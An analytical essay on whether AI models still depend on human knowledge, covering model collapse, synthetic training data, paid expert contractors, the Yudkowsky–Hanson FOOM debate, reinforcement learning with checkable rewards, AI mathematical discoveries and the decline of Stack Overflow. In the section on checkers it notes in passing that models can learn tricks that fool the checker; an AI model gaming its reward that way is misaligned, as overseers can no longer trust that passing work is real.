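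Human language is also passed from learner to learner, and it has not collapsed over many generations. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple networks in which a language becomes structured over generations of learners instead of degrading. But people also use language to get things done, so they can correct misunderstandings when something goes wrong.

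The remedy for collapse works with old human text, which would still be available during a writers' strike, and this matters a great deal for the global brain thesis. But Gerstgrasser's regression also assumes that the truth never changes, since the coefficients are the same in round 100 as in round 1. An archive that ends in 2024 can stop models from losing what people knew by then, but it has no information about events in 2026.

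### Adding a checker

A developer can also filter the synthetic data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each example, and the next generation of the model learns only from the accepted ones. Each decision passes on a little of the verifier's knowledge without the verifier having to explain it.

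In one test, researchers trained an image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits then looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 pictures in the collection. Without the filter, the digits deteriorated badly.

The verifier also limits how good the model can become. In Yi and colleagues' regression model, repeated filtering moves the estimate towards the value the verifier favours. Suppose the true average height is 170 centimetres, a model starts with an estimate of 160, and the verifier favours examples close to 172. The estimate improves until it reaches 170, then gets worse as it rises to 172, where it settles. Early gains level off or partly reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. The process still has a fixed point, as Heylighen predicted, but the verifier's knowledge determines where it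 is.

If the verifier has more knowledge than the model, the fixed point can be a large improvement. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. An automatic check can verify proofs and some programs. In most other fields, the verifier has to be a person or a model that learned from people.

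### How much synthetic text developers use

Synthetic text now makes up a large part of some training sets. The American company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its supplier DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in a 22-trillion-token corpus for *K2-Horizon* (2026). These developers describe their data in unusual detail. Many leading companies also make synthetic data, but according to *It's All Training* none of their datasets are public.

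Rephrasing works well partly because a person has already supplied the content. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results on many subjects when used alone, and mixtures containing them showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The researchers tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so the effects over many generations could differ.

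SYNTH, a dataset from the French company PleIAs, is a more extreme case because the company used it to train models without any ordinary web text. PleIAs made it by turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. The models trained on far fewer tokens than Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and scored 4.7 percentage points below it on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open-ended ones. They did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

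SYNTH still depends on people for its content. Volunteers wrote the articles and chose most of them for their importance. The smaller models that generated the text learned part of their task from examples written by a leading language model, which had learned from human writing. SYNTH shows that a small, well-chosen part of human writing can teach a model a great deal.

### Has human text run out?

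Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that if trends continue, training sets will become as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means using more text than is most efficient for a model's size.

Developers already seem to be short of good text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the supply of high-quality human text no longer grows fast enough for leading models, so data rather than computing power has begun to limit their training. Some website owners have also started to block the programs that collect training text.

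The published figures fit this account but don't prove it. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. If all the synthetic text went into the Arcee and K2-Horizon mixes, each contained about 12 trillion tokens from other sources. That is less than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, so synthetic text would account for all of the growth since then in these two mixes. But neither developer is among the largest, and both may have rejected poor pages rather than run out of good ones.

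A shortage of text has not stopped progress. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete kept rising into 2026. This is consistent with Villalobos and colleagues, who forecast when developers would run out of new public text and suggested that synthetic data and more efficient learning might sustain progress after that.

### People paid to teach models

Developers also buy human knowledge that was never on the web. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter considers this one large reason why models have kept improving since developers collected most of the web. In the simplest case, people are paid to compare two answers and pick the better one. Experts may also write realistic problems and rules for grading the answers, such as a list of the points a good legal memo has to cover. Another model can then apply these rules to thousands of attempts.

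Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, does this kind of work in the evenings. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, she writes tasks about fictional cases for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI. One task asks a model to write the social history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers. Kozak's team has 40 people, and she thinks hundreds work on the project. She earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours helping real families.

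In February 2026, Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. Experts earned up to $100 an hour. The figures are from Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

The spending has grown since then. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by the news site The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would be some $2.3 million a day. Mercor is one of several such companies, alongside Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, so the industry total is higher.

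Other specialists build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises and a program scores the outcome. K2-Horizon's developers had their largest model work with search engines, isolated computers and simulated users. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs them, in July 2026. People still have to decide what an environment contains and what counts as success, but once they have built it, a model can practise there as often as its developer likes.

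### Fewer people, with rarer knowledge

Developers need less new writing from the general public, because they can keep the old text, rephrase it and filter the results. They rely more on specialists, and are spending more on them. These contractors number in the tens of thousands, compared with the millions of people who wrote the web, so they form a much smaller human network than the one Heylighen had in mind.

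Developers' rising spending on expert data shows that it is worth the price to them, but not that models need it to improve. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has written that people will teach an agent to do something once so that the agent can do it a million times. He has an obvious interest in this prediction. If he is right, though, each lesson leaves less to teach, and specialists will stay in demand only while models lack some skills or the knowledge in some professions keeps changing.

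There seem to be plenty of such skills left. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions in the 29 AI benchmarks it covers. The figure is 29 of 36 for computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because Mercor sells data to fill such gaps and an occupation without a public benchmark may still appear in private training data. But it does suggest the work is moving from general subjects to particular jobs.

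Experts also lose control of what they have taught once it is written down. In March 2026, a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, and a copy was allegedly priced at $1 million. By Kannegieter's figures, Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day. If the experts all stopped work, developers could keep using the knowledge already recorded, as they do with old web pages.

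The need for current information, by contrast, does not diminish as models improve. Somebody has to report an event, or an instrument has to record it, before a model can learn of it by searching or retraining. This part of Heylighen's claim about the closed machine holds up best, although it makes the network necessary as a source of news rather than as the place where the thinking happens.

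## Can models learn things that no person has written down?

Some new knowledge can be discovered without reports of new events. An undiscovered proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and timing two programs shows which one is faster. If models can make such discoveries by themselves, they may need people to report events but not to extend what is known.

### Content or design

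In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one system might improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else, an event he called "FOOM". Hanson expected many systems to improve together, as firms in an economy do.

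Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson took Cyc seriously, and inferred that they had extremely different pictures of how intelligence works. The next day, in *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson argued that humanity mostly inherits "content" from its past, meaning the countless small innovations that competition has built up in cells, minds, habits and industries. Changes to the underlying design, or architecture, are rarer. He accused Yudkowsky of imagining an AI that reinvents everything from its architecture and raw data.

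Yudkowsky denied holding that view. He thought a well-designed mind would need some data, but much less than a human does. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later "a huge pool of e-data" would be enough, a phrase that fairly well describes what models learn from in pre-training.

### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned to play. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore about 1,600 possible continuations. This lookahead catches mistakes, so the moves it favours are usually better than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusts the network to better predict those moves and the game's actual winner. The improved network guides a better lookahead,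 and the cycle repeats.

After three days and nearly five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people developed over centuries. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn this capturing pattern early. It also came to prefer some corner variations that nobody had known, so in Go, at least, a machine learned things that no person had written down.

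Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. He granted that Go is a closed system, so Hanson could still assume that the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it were false, and he asked people to watch for evidence against it.

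Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists, and they beat people at particular tasks without together forming a mind. According to AI Impacts, he thinks more broadly that intelligence comes mostly from having many tools that are not fully general, so a system as capable as an economy would need a great many of them in complicated combinations.

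### What language models did to the argument

Both men could cite language models as evidence. The models' basic design is simple and general, but they are useless until they have been trained on an enormous amount of human content.

Yudkowsky said in 2021, after the release of GPT-3, that events had supported a more extreme version of his view than the one he had held. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how quickly more computing power improves it. He also concluded, unexpectedly, that if scaling alone can take a system to human level or a little beyond, such systems might exist for some time before any FOOM.

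In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson (2023) remained unconvinced by the alarm over ChatGPT. FOOM seemed to him to require a chain of unlikely assumptions, including that one system would find a way to improve much faster than its rivals across a wide range of tasks.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what happened and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since leading models have not needed to import its hand-written facts. Hanson correctly predicted that AI designs would converge and that developers could easily share improvements. Most developers now use the same design, the transformer, and sometimes combine two related image models by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the computing power that developers used for training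 doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020.

Hanson predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Pre-training fits this prediction better than AlphaGo Zero does. But the prediction was about where ability comes from, and a model that starts with human content need not be limited to it.

### How a checker teaches

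A common version of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, begins with a problem for which the model writes several different solutions, say eight. A program compares each final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward r of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each solution then gets a score relative to the group:

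Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of the eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it can learn methods that people never use. It can also learn tricks that fool the checker, because training rewards any answer that passes the check.

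If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore works only on problems the model already solves occasionally. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model with random weights would almost never pass a check. If an answer consists of 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, random guessing would produce it about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

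Human text makes the first successes in reinforcement learning possible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero started as a model that DeepSeek had pre-trained on trillions of tokens, and the initial 15.6% came from that pre-training.

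### Tasks that nobody set

People usually also supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence by having one model both invent problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 3 turns the input 5 into 13. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 13, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer can check each answer by running code.

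The model also gets a reward for inventing tasks of a useful difficulty. If it solves its own task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, except that the reward is zero for tasks it always or never solves. For example, a task solved in two out of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75. This trains the model to propose tasks at the edge of its ability, where it can learn most.

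A model with 7 billion weights trained this way improved by about 10 percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics. It narrowly beat earlier models of its kind trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Its mathematics scores rose by 15 points, although it practiced only with code.

"Zero" refers only to this last stage. Alibaba had already pre-trained the model on a huge collection of text and code, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of task. The programming language, Python, is also a human invention. The experiment shows that a model can set its own exercises once people have given it a programming language, broad pre-training and a reliable way to check its answers.

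David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend this beyond mathematics and code. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot take AI far past what people know. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. Either model could learn that its inherited ideas were wrong only by making predictions, acting and observing the results.

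Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn over long periods from measurable consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A user might set a goal of getting fitter, and the agent could track their heart rate, sleep and steps. Their main example of progress is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

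Developers are still some way from this, since they keep paying for practice environments that teach particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) notes that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. Silver and Sutton's proposal also leaves people a large role, because someone has to decide which measurements stand for a good outcome. A higher exam score, for example, is easy to measure but may come from memorising the wrong things.

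### New abilities or old ones?

Zhao also co-wrote an influential argument that reinforcement learning adds less than it seems to. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, and its attempts are independent, its chance of success within k attempts is

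1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, and after training it solves six of them every time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 20% to 60%. With 32 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained one would still solve only six.

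Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied mostly brought out abilities the original models already had. Training models on a stronger model's solutions, however, gave them abilities they had lacked.

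One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, particularly when it has many chances to guess. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its final answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on competition mathematics, even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model spots mistakes in reasoning, which is harder to check than a final answer.

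In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model never solved within the attempts allowed. On other tasks, including some in mathematics, its advantage at high k stayed flat or shrank. So training can extend what a small model can do, but does not always.

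The dispute matters less for the global brain thesis than it seems, because an ability can be latent in a model without any person having it. Suppose a proof needs two unusual steps, and a model takes each one once in 1,000 attempts. It will take both about once in a million attempts. If an easier problem rewards the first step alone, training might raise that step's probability to 90%, and the model would then produce the full proof about once in 1,100 attempts. No person knew the proof until a checker picked it out, even if one could say it was in the model from the start.

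### Goertzel's halo

Ben Goertzel has long expected machines to surpass people, but he doubts that language models will do it alone. In an early 2024 interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he said they were confined to "a little halo" around the knowledge people have already created. That knowledge is far larger than any one person's, which is why the models seem general. He thought they recombined it well but produced derivative work and lacked the reliable multi-step reasoning an original scientific paper requires.

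Goertzel guessed that transformers might make up 20% of a machine with human-level intelligence, alongside logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, recorded in November 2023, he treated the choice of central component as the main question, since OpenAI was also attaching other tools to its language models. He also expected that combining transformers with AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, would make them better at planning. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is a step in that direction, so today's models differ somewhat from the systems he was criticising.

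### Mathematics

Mathematics has been the hardest test for Goertzel's view. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch AI launched the most difficult tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

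The people who wrote these problems already know the answers, so a high score shows that a model can solve problems at the frontier of human knowledge but doesn't show that it can go beyond it. Automatic checking also depends on those answers being correct. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Erdős problem 1196 tested whether a model could discover something new, because nobody had solved it. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in 1966. Jared Lichtman, an expert on primitive sets, had worked on it for years when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof. Its approach surprised him. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, everyone working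 on the subject had translated such questions from analysis into probability, a step that people find very natural, but the model's proof did not use it.

A system that only imitated the literature would probably have made the usual move too. The proof may still combine known techniques, as most human proofs do, but if experts had looked for it for decades and failed, it lay outside the halo by any useful measure. But this is a single case, and people had posed the problem and judged it worth solving.

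On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger body of work. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, a report by The Next Web (2026), says that the results include one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Specialists have had almost no time to examine the papers, so not all of the results can yet be counted as established theorems.

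A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the logic, but a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or valuable. A large share of these results could be correct but of little interest.

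### Enzymes and research papers

Claims of discovery are harder to assess in biology. Anthropic says its model Claude helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 23 September 2026). But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

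If the group is right, Claude had access to human work that a search of the published literature would not find. The model may still have contributed something, such as a connection that the researchers had missed. To find out, one would have to check which of Claude's conclusions went beyond what the group had told it. Until someone does, the case is poor evidence for independent discovery. It fits Goertzel's halo if the halo also surrounds what people tell a model in private.

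*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a cleaner test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

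Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the agents failed at the part that can't be checked automatically. A program can confirm that an experiment runs, but deciding whether the experiment answers the question and whether the evidence supports the conclusion takes judgement.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans supervised the work. Much of AI research is also engineering with measurable results, such as making training faster, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well at that too. Claude may therefore lead a quarter of the work at Anthropic and still be unable to produce a paper that other researchers would accept. Even if the ratings are generous, the rise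 within six months is very fast.

### The price of a check

How long it takes to test an idea largely explains the pattern in these cases. Suppose a model has a good idea once in 10,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt in a second, the model will find about nine good ideas a day. If each check is a laboratory experiment that takes a month, and the laboratory runs one at a time, the first success will take more than 800 years on average. More laboratories or better guesses would shorten the wait, but neither would make cells grow faster. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even a drug designed with AI's help needs trials that can't be completed overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow self-improvement.

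In fields where answers can be checked easily and exactly, models have already gone beyond what people had written. Go and formal proof are the clearest examples, and Goertzel's halo no longer describes what models can do there. Programming is similar when good tests exist. Yudkowsky's "world-wrecking assumption" has therefore failed in mathematics, where few facts have to be learned by observation. It has not yet failed in biology, where the dispute over the enzyme is about who made the observations.

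People also still choose most of the questions. Erdős and his colleagues posed problem 1196, mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, and human researchers supplied the questions for Kirgis and colleagues' agents. *Absolute Zero* automates the choice, but it selects tasks only for their difficulty, which a program can measure by how often a model solves them. Nobody has written a program that can tell whether a solution would matter to anyone.

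## What happens to the human network when people consult models?

Models still depend on people for news and for most of the questions they work on, but those people now consult models too. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message no longer posts the question where others can read the answer. This could weaken the network that models learned from, but models could also help its members find and understand one another.

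### Why networks produce new ideas

Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich call human societies "collective brains". In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argue that rates of innovation depend heavily on how connected people are, how faithfully they copy one another and how much they differ. "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart," Muthukrishna says in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016).

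On this theory, new ideas come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and, above all, new combinations of existing ideas. More connections give each person more ideas to combine. Faithful copying matters because losses compound. If each learner keeps 85% of what the teacher knew, only about 20% remains after ten handovers, compared with about 90% if each learner keeps 99%. In a simulation described in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another evolved large brains under a wide range of conditions only when copying was more than about 85% faithful. Populations that began by learning mostly alone needed almost perfect copying.

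Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that too many connections can make people conform, and very faithful copying can make them alike. Differences supply the material for new combinations but make it harder to cooperate. In their model, each person can learn an amount b, spread over M subjects. Someone with b = 12 can reach a depth of 12 in one subject or 3 in each of four. Specialists know more about their subjects but have less in common with the people they need to work with. Large societies can support more specialists, but they need them in different fields, since, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out, New York would not survive long with only kidney doctors.

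### Questions that other people never see

Models can weaken the connections between people, as the decline of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows. Its answers are public, so a reply to one person can help thousands of others, and model developers have used them as training text. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the previous rate of decline, that fall would have taken almost three years.

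To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. They fitted the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated

where "treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size, and the week effect for anything that hit all the sites at once, such as holidays. What remains is β, the change specific to Stack Overflow. For example, if Stack Overflow lost 30% of its posts while the other sites lost 7%, its relative fall would be 1 − 0.70/0.93, or about 25%.

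They actually estimated that posting fell, relative to the comparison sites, by about 25% after six months and by 15% on average over the whole period. The true effect was probably larger, because ChatGPT may have reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Novices and experts both posted less, and votes per post hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions from beginners.

People have since almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014 (the busiest month), 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. These counts exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper.

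We can't attribute all of this to models. The comparison with other sites ends in May 2023, and almost half of the fall since 2014 came before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame unfriendly moderation. Research cited in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) found that 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But people had complained about moderation for years, and the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, compared with about 109,000 in 2025.

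Easy questions have declined the most. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI system grade questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes.

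This is too optimistic, because the shares are of a much smaller total. KIberblick counts only 4,166 questions on Stack Overflow in December 2025. If the shares held across the whole site, advanced questions fell 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, while basic questions fell about 99%.

Early evidence that models might encourage new combinations of topics is also out of date. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li, who counted questions that combined topics in ways new to the site. These questions increased by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. The data end in 2023, and the whole site now receives fewer than 1,672 questions a month.

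Programmers still ask questions, but they now ask chatbots in private. The company that runs a chatbot may learn from these conversations, but other programmers and rival companies can't see them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench whichever company attracts users first.

In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community says that claims that the site is dead "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". That is fair for old knowledge, since the archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The argument is less convincing for new software, because nobody can look up a solution that exists only in someone else's chat history.

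In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) note that models could also support a community by helping its members answer more questions. According to Han and colleagues, Reddit, where people also go for company, has not seen a comparable decline.

### An encyclopaedia without editors

Wikipedia's readership has fallen, though by much less than the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed AI systems and search engines that answer questions directly, and young people's move to social video. PPC Land adds that total visits rose over the same period because visits by automated programs increased by more than human visits fell.

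A programme that copies a Wikipedia article will not fix its mistakes or donate to the site. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. That is plausible, since Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, but a fall in readership does not by itself show that editing has fallen.

Grokipedia is an attempt to run an encyclopaedia without human editors. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with almost 900,000 articles produced by its model Grok. Readers can edit Wikipedia's articles, but on Grokipedia they can only suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

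Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopaedias soon after the launch in *What did Elon change?* (2025). They found that much of Grokipedia was highly derivative of Wikipedia, including articles without the licence notice for reused Wikipedia text. Its articles were much longer and cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed most from Wikipedia's.

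Grokipedia shows that a company can take the work of Wikipedia's volunteers and change who decides what counts as a good source. Because it began with their work, it doesn't show that a model can replace them. Triedman and Mantzarlis studied an early version, and a better model might choose more reliable sources. But a reader who disagrees with Grok's decision cannot argue about it with other editors on equal terms, as she could on Wikipedia.

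### Copying answers and copying understanding

Models can make copying more faithful. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received suggestions from a language model. With the model's help, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, and the researchers found signs that the model had passed on the habits of the best agents. Novices might otherwise have taken months to learn these habits, or never learned them.

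An answer can spread without the reasons for it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes between trusting a reliable source and understanding why a claim is true. Hila thinks that people who can always get a reliable answer have less incentive to understand why it is true. If enough of them stop trying, fewer people could notice when an answer is wrong.

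Hila's case is philosophical, but an experiment supports part of it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm, so the loss depends on how a model is designed and used.

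Online threads also preserve useful disagreement. KIberblick notes that a Stack Overflow thread carried a date, objections and comments such as a warning that a solution had stopped working in version 3. A chatbot's answer usually comes without that history, so the user may get an instruction that is correct today and have no way of telling when it becomes outdated.

### Better stories that are more alike

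*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, tested how models affect variety. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing how they had been written.

Stories by writers who could get five ideas from GPT-4 scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories people wrote alone. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept help, even though the stories as a whole became less varied as more writers accepted it.

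How developers train models may be part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the added similarity came from the model's text.

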